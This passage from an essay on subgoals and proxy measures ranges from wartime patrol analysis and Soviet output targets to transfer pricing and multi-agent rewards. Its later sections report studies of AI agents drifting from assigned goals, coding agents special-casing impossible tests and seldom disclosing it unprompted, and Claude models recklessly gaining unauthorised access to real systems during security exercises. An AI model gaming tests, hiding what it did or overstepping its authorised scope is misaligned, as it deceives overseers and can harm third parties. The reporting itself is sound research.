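This is roughly the area of sea one aircraft effectively searched in an hour. An aircraft flying at 150 knots that could see a surfaced submarine 10 miles away on either side should have covered 3,000 square miles an hour. Two regions achieved about a tenth of this, partly because submarines spent much of their time under water and partly because lookouts got too little practice at a very monotonous job. The remaining region did about a third as well as the other two, despite a great deal of flying. The submarines there were no more cautious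 than elsewhere, and even experienced squadrons had poor results.

The analysts found the explanation in the routes. Aircraft did three quarters of their flying in the zone nearest the shore and less than 1 per cent in the outermost zone, although an hour in the outermost zone produced about ten times as many sightings. The planning officers missed this because they looked at the number of sightings, most of which came from close inshore. With at least 75 times as many hours, the inshore zone would produce over seven times as many sightings even at a tenth of the rate. Morse and Kimball thought that an officer going by the count might have moved still more of the flying inshore.

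They estimated that moving 2,000 flying hours a month to the outermost zone would about double the region's sightings, as long as the submarines behaved as before. The move would barely reduce the inshore patrols but would multiply the flying in the outermost zone by 13, which implies that aircraft had been spending only about 170 hours a month there.

When the patrols spread out, submarines in the outer zone soon became more cautious, and sightings there fell to four or five per thousand hours. That was still about three times the inshore rate, so the move was worthwhile. But the original tenfold difference had greatly overstated the benefit, because it was measured before the submarines responded to the new patrol arrangement.

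Sightings per hour also left out any protection the inshore patrols gave ships by keeping submarines down. Submarines seldom came close to shore, and those that did stayed well submerged, perhaps because there were so many aircraft. If so, the better the patrols protected ships in this way, the fewer submarines they would see. Morse and Kimball acknowledged that sightings were not the only use of the patrols and that other considerations favoured flying inshore. The officers therefore moved only some of the flying.

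Another of their examples concerns the size of convoys. The aim was to get ships across the ocean, so the right measure was the share of ships lost. The number sunk could suggest that large convoys gave no extra protection, because an attack sank about as many ships from a large convoy as from a small one. But if an attack sinks three ships, a convoy of 30 loses 10 per cent and a convoy of 60 loses 5 per cent. The navy made its convoys larger, and average losses fell.

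A software team can make the officers' mistake if it directs agents to the parts of a program where they have found the most bugs. The team also needs to know how long the agents searched each part and how much harm bugs there could do, since a rarely searched payment system may matter more than a menu with many minor bugs.

### Costs that fall on another part

The two changes to the price service clashed because neither agent could see what the other was doing. Agents that have all the information can still harm the whole if their criteria give them no reason to use it. In a constructed example, two agents run a fruit shop. One buys strawberries, with the target of paying as little as possible per box. The other sets the selling price, with the target of earning the highest margin on each box sold. Boxes cost $6 each in an order of 100 and $5 each in an order of 200. Customers will buy 100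 boxes at $10 or 200 at $7.50, and anything left over spoils.

| Boxes bought | Price | Boxes sold | Cost | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10 | 100 | $600 | $1,000 | $400 |
| 200 | $7.50 | 200 | $1,000 | $1,500 | $500 |
| 200 | $10 | 100 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |

The buying agent orders 200 boxes because $5 is the lower cost per box. The pricing agent charges $10 because this gives a margin of $5 on each box sold instead of $2.50. Both get the best possible score, but the shop makes nothing. Neither score includes the 100 spoiled boxes. Telling each agent what the other plans to do would not help, because each would still score best by doing the same thing, but charging one of them for spoiled boxes might help.

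Spillovers can also be benefits. McKean wanted defence budgets to show what each military programme cost and achieved, but noted that a submarine force both deters nuclear war and fights limited wars. An official who judged the force by only one of these purposes could cut it too far. According to Watts, RAND's bomber study also missed a benefit, because choosing turboprops would have meant forgoing the jet technology that now powers the Air Force's fighters and bombers. That benefit is easier to see now than it was in 1950, and a study of one bombing strike could not count it.

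A team's result can hide what each AI agent contributed. *BOAD* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that automatically designs subagents for fixing software and chooses which ones should work together. One subagent might find the faulty code, another edit it and a third run the tests. Xu and colleagues decided against the simplest way to score a subagent, which is by how often the teams that use it succeed, because a subagent can score well just by working with good partners. They call this free-riding.

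The error can be large. Suppose teams solve 60 per cent of problems when they include an excellent fault-finder and 20 per cent when they don't. A useless subagent that works with the fault-finder in nine teams out of ten will have a success rate of 56 per cent. A subagent that raises any team's rate by 10 points, but has never worked with the fault-finder, will have a rate of 30 per cent. A developer who chooses between them by success rate will keep the useless one.

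Testing each subagent alone would not solve this, since one that only finds faults cannot fix anything by itself. Xu and colleagues instead have a language model read the record of the team's work and judge how much each subagent helped. The system also tries subagents in different teams, favouring those that have done well or that it has seldom tried. Using a 36-billion-parameter model, the resulting teams came second on the leaderboard of SWE-bench-Live, a benchmark of recent software problems, ahead of systems using larger models. The ranking alone doesn't show how much the credit assignment contributed. The judging model could also credit a confident report that only looked useful.

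A narrow criterion can also do harm when one subagent hands work to another. Before using a new subagent, the system rewrites its description to state exactly what information it needs and what it returns. A fault-finder, for instance, needs a summary of the reported problem. Xu and colleagues withhold other information because they suspect that irrelevant details make agents worse at unfamiliar problems. In their example, the model editing the code needs to know which line to change but not how anyone found the file. This works well if the line is right, but an editor that knows nothing about the search is less likely to notice if it is wrong, and can make a flawless change in the wrong place. The team's final tests may catch the error, but an editor judged only on whether its edit is clean would pass.

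### Work that passes but cannot be used

Xu and colleagues count a team as successful if its change passes all the tests. Most research on coding agents has used some version of this criterion, but in METR's study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed. Besides how the program behaves, a maintainer has to consider whether other people can understand the change, whether it fits how the project is built, and whether it will make later changes harder.

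Judging one change at a time by this wider criterion can still miss a fault, just as testing can. A maintainer who looked at either change to the price service by itself might well have accepted it, because the fault lay in the combination.

An average score can also hide how much of the work is usable. In a hypothetical example, an employer checks ten reports from each of two agents against ten requirements. Every report from the first agent meets eight of them. The second agent writes eight reports that meet all ten and two that meet none. Both agents average 80 per cent, but the employer can use eight of the second agent's reports as they stand and none of the first agent's.

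Which agent is more useful depends on how much work the repairs take. If the first agent's reports lack only small things, such as a date or a source, fixing all ten may take less time than writing two from scratch. If each report reaches a wrong conclusion, the agent may have saved the employer very little time, even though its average is still 80 per cent.

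## When the subgoal replaces the goal

The two agents in the fruit shop did harm because they had bad targets, and better targets might have prevented it. A different problem arises when someone keeps pursuing a subgoal after it has plainly stopped serving its purpose. The sociologist Robert Merton described this in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). An office needs its staff to follow rules reliably, so it teaches them to respect the rules, and some of them come to treat rule-following as the purpose of their work. Merton called this the displacement of goals.

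One of Merton's examples, taken from a newspaper report, was Bernt Balchen, the pilot who flew Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Officials ruled that Balchen could not become an American citizen because he had not lived in the United States for five continuous years. He had spent part of that time in Antarctica with Byrd, on an American expedition that sailed under the American flag. A residence rule is presumably meant to show that an applicant has a real tie to the country, and Balchen's absence was itself good evidence of such a tie.

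In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon argued that a subgoal can replace the goal because of what people notice. People in a department work on its subgoal, talk mostly to colleagues who share it and receive mostly information that bears on it, so they gradually stop noticing other consequences. In a study from the same year, Simon and DeWitt Dearborn asked 23 executives of one company to read a business case and name the most important problem. Five of the six sales executives named sales, compared with five of the other 17, although no bonus depended on the answer. The study is too small to do more than illustrate the idea.

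### Telling the faults apart

Goodhart's law is one of several other terms for similar failures. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording from 1997.

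Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, use the law to explain reward hacking, which means scoring well on a reward or test without doing what it was meant to measure. Early in training, a higher reward usually goes with better work. Under stronger optimization pressure, the model finds kinds of output that developers seldom used when building the evaluator, and the scores for those outputs depend mainly on superficial features.

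A model can also learn the wrong goal when its reward is correct. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) distinguish a badly specified objective from one the model has learned imperfectly. For example, a model trained to recognise insects may learn to look for leaves because most of the insects in its training pictures sat on leaves. It has learned something that usually accompanies the goal instead of the goal itself. Maier and colleagues also argue that developers need to limit optimization because nobody can tell in advance when more of it will start to do harm. They treat the gap between the objective and the model's behaviour as dangerous unless someone shows that it isn't.

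Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal, whatever the cause. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for cases where a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the task. In one of its examples, an agent's first search identifies the actress it needs for the next step, but the agent runs three more searches on the same film. In another, an agent that checks answers keeps rejecting ones that are already good enough. This kind of drift is close to what Merton described, except that it can happen within minutes.

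Suppose an employment agency wants to find people suitable jobs and counts how many interviews each staff member holds.

| Term | What an interviewer does | What is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Suboptimization | Chooses the timetable with the most interviews, in good faith | Nothing, or the criterion if more interviews do not mean more jobs found |
| Goodhart's law | Cuts interviews short once the agency rates staff by the count, so the count no longer predicts jobs found | The incentive, acting on an imperfect criterion |
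| Reward hacking | Records a brief greeting as an interview | The incentive, and a gap in the criterion |
| Goal drift | Starts the week trying to place people and ends it just getting through the queue | Attention |
| Goal displacement | Still rushes after the agency stops counting, because a full day of interviews has come to mean good work | Attention at first, and later what the interviewer values |

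The agency's records could look the same in most of these cases, so it would learn more by changing one thing at a time. If the rushing stops when the count no longer affects anyone's rating, the incentive caused it. If a reminder stops it, the interviewer's attention had wandered. Rushing that continues after both changes is the best evidence of goal displacement. The incentive can also lead to goal displacement, since years of being rated by a count may well teach people to value it.

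### Interviews, tonnes and body counts

V. F. Ridgway's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements* (1956) cites the sociologist Peter Blau's study of a public employment office that judged its staff by the number of interviews they held. The staff hurried through interviews and spent too little time finding people jobs. The office then introduced eight measures, including the number of placements and the share of interviews that led to one. Blau found that some interviewers responded by hiding job openings from their colleagues.

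Ridgway concluded that single measures, sets of measures and combined scores could all have harmful side effects. The article reviews other people's case studies, so it shows that the problem occurred in real workplaces but not how common it was. The saying that what gets measured gets managed, even when this harms the organisation, comes from a journalist's 2008 summary, though people sometimes credit it to Ridgway.

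The most famous stories come from the Soviet Union. In *The Problem of "Success Indicators" in Soviet Industry* (1958) and later books, the economist Alec Nove described how factories responded to output targets. A target in tonnes favoured heavy products, such as thick sheet steel, and a target in roubles favoured expensive materials. Nove drew largely on complaints in the Soviet press. These are good evidence that the practice existed, but weaker evidence of how common it was, because newspapers print the worst cases. Joseph Berliner's *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957) adds interviews with former Soviet managers who described such practices.

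The best-known story, about a factory that met its target by making one gigantic nail, comes from a cartoon in the satirical magazine *Krokodil*. Nikita Khrushchev did complain in a 1959 speech that factories made chandeliers as heavy as possible because their plans were set in tonnes, but a politician's speech is weaker evidence than factory records. The steel mill and the shoe plant in Montias are also illustrations rather than documented cases.

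Montias measures how much freedom a plant gains when its supervisor sees only totals. He defines the plant's autonomy as the most it can earn under supervision divided by the most it could earn without any. Suppose a mill could earn a bonus of 100 if left alone, but only 70 if it had to make the mix of steels the ministry wants. Its autonomy would be 0.7. If the ministry checks only totals and the mill can then earn 90, its autonomy rises to 0.9. If the bonus also depends on total tonnage, its autonomy is 1. Managers don't have to value tonnage for its own sake for this to happen, since even one who knows that the country needs thin steel will make thick steel if the bonus depends on tonnage.

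American commanders in Vietnam had no front line by which to judge their progress, so they counted bodies. Their strategy was to kill enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them. In a May 1967 memorandum, Alain Enthoven, who ran the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office, reported that the enemy had started the shooting in over 90 per cent of company-sized fights. An enemy who decides when to fight can largely decide how many men to lose, so even an honest count would have been a poor guide to whether the strategy could succeed.

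The count was also inflated. In *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith explain that commanders faced no penalty for overstating enemy losses, while a low figure could prompt awkward questions about American losses. During Operation Speedy Express, from December 1968 to May 1969, an American division reported killing 10,899 enemy soldiers but captured only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 reported deaths. The Army's inspector general later estimated that the operation might have caused 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties.

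It is less clear whether officers came to value the count for itself. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed Army generals who had served in Vietnam and published the results in *The War Managers* (1977). Sixty-one per cent thought that units often inflated the body count, and only 2 per cent considered it a valid measure of progress. They answered after the war had gone badly, so some may have remembered more doubt than they had felt. Still, their answers are better explained by people following an incentive they didn't believe in than by goal displacement.

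Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin (2018), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, compared places on either side of the boundary between Army and Marine commands. The Army relied more on firepower, and the Marines more on local security and development. The Marines' approach appears to have worked better, with fewer enemy attacks. Because the study compares whole strategies, it can't isolate the effect of counting bodies.

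### Agents that lose hold of a goal

In all these cases someone's career or bonus depended on the measure. Experiments can test whether AI agents still drift from a goal without such an incentive. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage shares for a fictional investment fund. An agent's instructions gave it one goal, such as keeping the carbon emissions of the fund's companies low, and the shares that served this goal were never the most profitable. The agent then received news articles and emails supporting the opposite goal, but no order to change.

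An agent's goal drift score was the drop in the share of its money that it invested according to its goal when it was put under pressure. An agent whose share fell from 80 to 60 per cent scored 0.2. When the goal was stated briefly, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if told to maximize profits, and between 0.25 and 0.37 if told to minimize emissions. Telling them that the assigned goal was their only goal greatly reduced the drift.

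Another test comes closer to goal displacement. The agent had to pursue profit first, as a step towards cutting emissions, and switch once the fund reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of seeking profit. In 240 runs, some with 64 steps of seeking profit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought and only occasionally failed to sell shares it should have sold.

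Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have gone wrong by returning to its goal without undoing what it had done for the subgoal. When nobody pressured it, almost all the shares it bought after the switch fit its goal, but the longer it had pursued profit, the more of its old, polluting shares it kept. If it had come to value profit for its own sake, it would probably have kept buying profitable shares too.

To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with an equally long stretch of one repeated token. Most models then drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions was probably not the main problem. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random sentences, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their own past behaviour. But most of the correlations behind this explanation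 were not statistically significant, and all four models date from 2024.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under pressure alone, all of these models kept to their goal almost perfectly for 30 steps. But when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and others named the right goal but did not fully return to it. In the longest version of the switching test, many put new money into the right shares but kept the wrong ones they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the tests.

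Part of this drift came from the researchers' unclear instructions, which led GPT-5-mini to misunderstand the task. It often fell short until they stated that the money it had to invest included the shares it already held. After that, it followed its goal consistently.

In a second setting, agents decided the order in which emergency room patients were seen. They were instructed to put insured patients first, but hospital messages and the deaths of critically ill patients put pressure on them to go by medical need. Most recent models resisted this pressure and so received low drift scores. A low score is treated as a success, but it shows only that the agent kept to the goal it was given. Many people would say that a hospital's higher objective requires going by medical need.

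An agent's existing values can also affect which instructions it drops. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents more readily abandoned rules that conflicted with security or privacy than rules that protected them. Under pressure, GPT-5 mini went from never breaking a rule that conflicted with privacy to breaking it almost every time. The model drifted from its assigned goal towards something it probably learned to value in training.

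### Tests that no correct program can pass

Coding agents face something closer to an incentive, since training and benchmarks both reward passing tests. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures what they do when honest work can't succeed. It alters the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradict the task's description or each other. For example, a program must add two numbers, but one test requires 2 plus 2 to equal 5. An agent can pass only by breaking the specification, for instance by making an exception for that sum, so every pass counts as cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 54 per cent of tasks in one version based on real software projects. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

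*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) ran the shorter programming tasks from this benchmark on models from late 2026. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 tasks (21.7 per cent), compared with 2.8 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 1.7 per cent for Haiku 5.5. Sonnet cheated on 43 per cent of the tasks whose tests contained one wrong answer, but on none of those whose tests contradicted each other, because a single special case couldn't satisfy both tests. The rate therefore depends partly on how easy it is to cheat.

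The cheating was reward hacking as defined above. It had little in common with goal drift, because the agents did not start out honestly and then gradually lose sight of the specification. In 16 of 55 cases of cheating, the agent wrote the exception into its first draft, before running any tests. The number of earlier failed attempts didn't distinguish the runs with cheating from the others.

In other measurements, cheating is harder to tell from honest error. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives agents visible tests that check each feature of a program separately, then runs hidden tests that combine the features. All the leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. *SpecBench* treats this gap as a measure of reward hacking, but an agent can also build each feature in good faith and fail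 to make them work together, as happened with the price service. Smaller models might show a larger gap simply because they are less able. Either way, the gap shows that the visible tests were not a faithful criterion.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by counting confirmed exploitation separately from unearned passes that an agent may not have sought deliberately. On five benchmarks, confirmed exploitation generally rose with successive models, then fell with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The models did not all have the same access to the internet and to a project's history, so differences in opportunity could explain some of the change.

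### Reckless work on an assigned task

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. None of the instructions limited which systems they could target. The higher objective was to find out, without harming anyone, what the models could do, and solving the exercise was a means to that.

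Anthropic found that the models were reckless, because they kept trying to solve the exercise even where this could do harm. Their reasoning was also biased, because they interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. Anthropic at first accepted the models' statements that they thought they were in a simulation, and later regretted relying on these statements alone. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did.

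The models differed in what would stop them. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. When researchers replayed the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5 kept saying it was in a simulation. Clearer signs that the environment was real made it more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm but barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

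Anthropic then built a similar exercise that was in fact simulated. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke such behaviour. In every harmful run, the model had correctly stated that something about the situation was fake.

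Training may have contributed. Anthropic searched its training records for cases where a model recognised a constraint, argued its way around it and then broke it. It flagged roughly 2 to 4 per cent of episodes. The most common argument was that the tests would not check, which appeared in 42 per cent of the flagged episodes from Mythos 5's training. But these cases did not become more common as training went on, and Anthropic found no single cause. In a simulation of another company's incident, none of Anthropic's production models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to exploit its rewards did so in 38 per cent of runs. Learning to exploit tests can evidently affect conduct well outside the tests, unlike the step rewards described earlier.

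Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions on data or tools, used a software flaw, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should have stopped. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than in the September cases.

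### Valuing the subgoal or misjudging the limits

The models may have valued passing the test or finishing the exercise for its own sake, as Merton's officials valued their rules, or they may have been trying to do what the user wanted and misjudged what that allowed. Telling the models clearly what the limits are should change their behaviour a lot in the second case but little in the first.

In Ghosh's experiment, adding a sentence that told Sonnet not to make exceptions for particular tests reduced its cheating from 22 of 60 tasks to one, and it solved the ordinary tasks as well as before. An agent devoted to passing tests would not have stopped cheating so easily. Opus 4.7's response to clues about authorisation suggests the same conclusion.

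But Sonnet probably knew the limits and did not apply that knowledge while it was working on the tests, much as March and Simon's department members overlook what lies outside their subgoal. Telling it that the session was being recorded, without adding anything about what was allowed, reduced the cheating to six tasks. When Ghosh asked the models for a final report, they disclosed the exception in all 55 cases. Without being asked, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned it in none of 52, though they mostly wrote no visible text.

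Some evidence suggests that a subgoal can attract an agent even when the subgoal is useless. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent in a grid world that always fetched a key when it needed one to open a door. When the key was useless, the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and in 67.3 per cent when it lay on one of two paths to the goal. The agent may have treated the key as valuable in itself. It may instead have guessed that the key would be useful, since keys in such puzzles usually are, and picking it up did no harm.

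*Instrumental Choices* (2026) tested whether agents would break a rule to complete a task. They seldom did. Making the forbidden shortcut more useful or necessary for success increased violations more than raising the stakes did. The experiments found no direct evidence that the models were planning against their users. The agents may have broken the rule in order to finish the task, or they may have taken the lack of any other route as a sign that the shortcut must be acceptable.

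Claude Mythos 5 is the hardest case to explain as a misunderstanding. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the rest of the run, were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. The model could judge the situation correctly, but pursuing the exercise seems to have distorted its judgement. Even so, it stopped when the evidence left no room for doubt, which an agent that valued the exercise above everything else would not have done. A clearer brief would probably have been enough for Opus 4.7 or Sonnet, but Mythos 5 might have found a reading that let it continue.

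## Making local choices count their effects elsewhere

In the fruit shop, neither agent's target included the boxes that spoiled, so a clearer brief would not have prevented the loss. One group of remedies changes the local criterion so that whoever does one part of the work also counts the harm or benefit their choices cause elsewhere. Wartime analysts did this by measuring different jobs in one unit, economists hoped to do it with prices, and AI researchers now try to do it with rewards that measure each agent's effect on the team.

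### One unit for different jobs

Morse and Kimball compared uses of aircraft in the second half of 1942. Escorting threatened convoys saved about 30 ships per hundred flights, patrolling the Bay of Biscay saved 4 to 5, and escorting every convoy saved 3. Escorting every convoy saved only a tenth as many ships per flight as escorting threatened ones because submarines attacked or threatened convoys only about a tenth of the time.

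The figure for the Bay took more judgement, because a hundred flights there sank about half a submarine and the analysts had to decide how many merchant ships that was worth. A submarine survived about ten months on patrol and sank 0.8 ships a month, so destroying one might save eight ships. But Germany was building enough submarines and was short of trained crews, who needed six months of training. On this view the Germans lost six months of patrols with each sinking, which Morse and Kimball counted as about six ships. The flights also delayed other submarines by about a month in total, worth roughly one more ship. A hundred flights therefore saved about five ships (4 + 1) on the first estimate and four (3 + 1) on the second.

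The lower estimate is generous, because at 0.8 ships a month, the rate Morse and Kimball used for the raids on the bases, the same reasoning gives 3.2 ships, hardly more than routine escort. When they compared very different tactics, they treated results within a factor of about three as equal, because the estimates were rough and left out things nobody could quantify. By this rule, threatened convoys came first, since they were at least six times as good a use of an aircraft as anything else. The comparison did not show whether the next aircraft should patrol the Bay or escort a convoy not known to be in danger.

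The figures were also averages over the flights in those six months, but a commander needs to know what the next hundred flights will save. Once every threatened convoy has an escort, adding another aircraft there may save very little. The averages quickly went out of date, though a unit can stay sound even when the values measured in it change severalfold within a year. In the late summer of 1942, as German submarines began to carry receivers that detected the radar of approaching aircraft, the area a patrol in the Bay effectively searched per hour fell to about a fifth of its earlier level. By mid-1943, a new radar that the receivers could not detect had restored the search rate.

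The choice of unit can reverse a decision. Bombs caused more than half of the casualties among British cruisers, counting both damaged and sunk ships, which might suggest more protection against bombs. Analysts at the Admiralty instead counted the months of service lost, with 36 months for a sunk cruiser because a new one took that long to build. By this measure, a torpedo casualty was about three times as serious as a bomb casualty. Much of the harm from bombs also came from near misses that exploded under water. Morse and Kimball concluded that new cruisers needed better protection below the waterline, even if that meant less armour above it.

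Morse and Kimball were wary of using money as the common unit when comparing raids on factories with attacks on ships, because the price of a building can be very different from its value to a nation at war. Inside an organisation, though, someone can set prices to reflect what things are worth to the organisation.

### Prices inside an organisation

A planner can use a common unit to compare all the uses of an aircraft and assign it, or set a good price and let the user choose. In McKean's 1953 example, the US Navy had begun to sell clothing, printing and sea transport to military units instead of providing them free on request. The units then had to take into account that these things had other uses.

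McKean thought this would work only if the prices, and the money each user received, brought the users' criteria closer to those at the top. Soldiers who buy their clothes from an allowance will look after them much as the Defense Department would wish. If they also had to buy their rifles and hand grenades from it, their choices might suit the department rather badly. McKean did not explain why, but the reason is probably who bears the consequences. A soldier who neglects a coat gets cold and has to pay for the next one, whereas a soldier who economises on grenades keeps the whole saving while much of the danger falls on the rest of the unit. The price makes the soldier take account of what a grenade costs other people, but not of how it benefits them.

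In *On the Economics of Transfer Pricing* (1956), Jack Hirshleifer worked out what one division of a firm should charge another. If the firm can buy and sell the item in a competitive market, the divisions should use the market price. If no such market exists, the selling division should charge its marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. These rules assume that the divisions do not affect each other's costs or sales in other ways.

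Some invented figures show how a wrong price can raise total costs. A central repair depot has fixed costs of $600,000 a year and spends another $400 on each repair. If it does 1,000 repairs a year, it must charge $1,000 for each to cover its costs. An air base that can do the same repair itself for $700 saves $300 from its own budget, but the air force as a whole spends $300 more, because the depot could have done the repair for an additional $400. If 200 repairs leave the depot, it has to raise its price to $1,150, which gives other bases a reason to leave as well.

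Laura Baldwin and Glenn Gotz of RAND examined this problem in *Transfer Pricing for Air Force Depot-Level Reparables* (1998). The US Air Force included overheads in the prices it charged its units for depot repairs, which could make local repair look cheaper even when it cost the Air Force more. They proposed charging units the extra cost of each repair and recovering the fixed costs separately.

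A price also has little effect on a buyer who can always get more money. Enthoven and Rowen (1961), in *Defense Planning and Organization*, compared the American military departments to a college student whose father pays the bills. A household with a fixed income has to choose between a car and a set of law books, whereas the student has to persuade his father, whose answer depends on what the student asks for and how he spent the last of the money. The departments likewise treated their budgets as negotiable. An orchestrator would be in the father's position if it charged its subagents for computing time but gave more budget to any that ran out.

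### Calculating the prices

Nobody can look up the market price of a place in a bug checker's queue. George Dantzig and Philip Wolfe published a method in 1960 that can calculate such prices without requiring the centre to know everything the parts could do. It has four steps:

1. Each part proposes a plan, stating what the plan is worth and how much of the shared resource it needs.
2. The centre finds the best mix of the proposals so far that stays within the limit. The calculation also gives a price for the resource, which is the amount by which one more unit would raise the total.
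3. The centre announces the price, and each part proposes the plan that is worth most after paying it.
4. The centre and the parts repeat the second and third steps until no part has a proposal that would improve the mix.

Three copies of the earlier bug-finder each search a different program and share a checker with 180 slots. Each copy can send either 40 reports with 20 real bugs or 100 reports with 25.

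| Round | Price per slot | Score of careful search | Score of wide search | Best mix afterwards | Bugs confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 25 | wide searches only, with 180 of 300 reports checked | 45 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 20 − 10 = 10 | 25 − 25 = 0 | two careful, one wide | 65 |
| 3 | about 0.083 | 16.7 | 16.7 | no change | 65 |

When slots don't count against a proposal, every finder proposes the wide search. One report in four is real, so another slot would confirm 0.25 bugs on average. Once finders subtract 0.25 bugs for each slot they use, the careful search is better for them. The centre now has both kinds of proposal, and two careful searches and one wide one use exactly 180 slots. Changing another search from careful to wide would take 60 more slots and add five bugs, so a slot is now worth 5 ÷ 60, or about 0.083 bugs.

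The price of 0.25 would also have corrected the original example, with one finder and 40 slots, because the finder would have chosen the careful search. Any price between about 0.083 and 0.5 would have done the same. With 100 or more slots for one finder, slots are no longer scarce, so the price should be zero.

In the last round both searches score the same, so the price alone doesn't lead the finders to the right combination. If all three chose the wide search, the checker would again confirm only 45 bugs. The centre therefore has to assign the plans as well as announce the price.

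The method also needs the problem to be convex, which means that any mix of two possible plans must also be possible. With 200 slots, the calculated best plan is one and a third wide searches and one and two thirds careful ones, which would find 66.7 bugs. If each finder has to do one or the other, the best result is only slightly lower, at 65 bugs with 20 slots idle. But for two agents choosing between lists and dictionaries, a half-and-half mix would be the worst choice.

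Davis and Whitford (1981) note in *The Generalized Hierarchical Model* that researchers soon noticed that this exchange of prices and proposals resembles decision-making in a hierarchy. They also describe tests by Davis and Talavage of related three-level models, in which managers tried to meet goals set from above. Prices alone were the least effective signal to the top level, and the model that relied on them failed to settle on a solution in every test until the researchers changed it substantially. Reporting how far each manager had missed its goals led to nearly the best result. In *On the Nonoptimality of Three-Level Goal Programming Composition Models*, Davis and Whitford (1986) showed that all the models they examined could end at a poor solution when several solutions or several sets of prices fitted equally well, much as both searches do in the last round above. They doubted that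 the models would help real organisations much.

The method also assumes that every proposal is accurate, which is a problem in real organisations. Enthoven and Rowen thought that rivalry between the services encouraged them to underestimate the costs of their weapons and overestimate the performance. A bug-finder could similarly exaggerate the merits of its plan to get the centre to choose it.

### Rewarding the difference an agent makes

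Another approach waits for the result and then asks how much of it depended on each agent. A difference reward is the result of the whole with the agent's action minus the result without it. In the notation used earlier, an agent that chooses *x* while the rest of the system does *y* receives

*D*(*x*) = *W*(*x*, *y*) − *W*(0, *y*),

where 0 stands for doing nothing. The second term is the same whatever the agent chooses, so any choice that raises *D* raises *W* by the same amount. The criterion is therefore faithful for a given *y*. "Nothing" is only one possible comparison. According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, any reward of this form has the property, and a designer can also compare the agent's action with its average action.

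In the fruit shop, profit would be zero without either agent, so each agent's difference reward equals the profit. The pricing agent, facing 200 boxes, would now charge $7.50 and earn the shop $500 instead of nothing. But suppose the shop starts with 100 boxes at $10, for a profit of $400. Cutting the price alone reduces the profit to $150, and ordering 200 boxes alone reduces it to zero. Each agent is doing its best given the other's choice, so the shop can stay at $400. Difference rewards make each agent count its effect on the whole system, but they don't ensure that both agents change their choices together, as reaching $500 requires.

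Rewarding every agent with the result of the whole would also be faithful. But in a large team, each agent's reward depends mostly on what the others do, so it has trouble learning which of its own actions helped. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer described removing some of this noise by subtracting the result without the agent from the result of the whole. They called the difference the "wonderful life" utility because, as *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) explains, it is roughly the change in the whole if the agent "had never existed".

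*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* compared the two rewards with a more conventional one in a simulation. Each of 168 agents chose a night of the week to visit a bar that was best with only a few visitors. The ideal arrangement put six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the remaining night. Agents that received the whole group's reward eventually found this arrangement. In a version where only one night counted, they took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as agents with the difference reward.

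The conventional reward gave each agent an equal share of the value of its own night, and the group performed poorly and got worse over time. Suppose a night is worth 60 in total with six visitors and 56 with seven. An agent on a different, crowded night, where its share is almost nothing, would receive 8 by becoming the seventh visitor, although the move would lower the total value of the night it joins by 4. The difference reward for the move is −4, so the agent stays where it is.

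### Credit among language models

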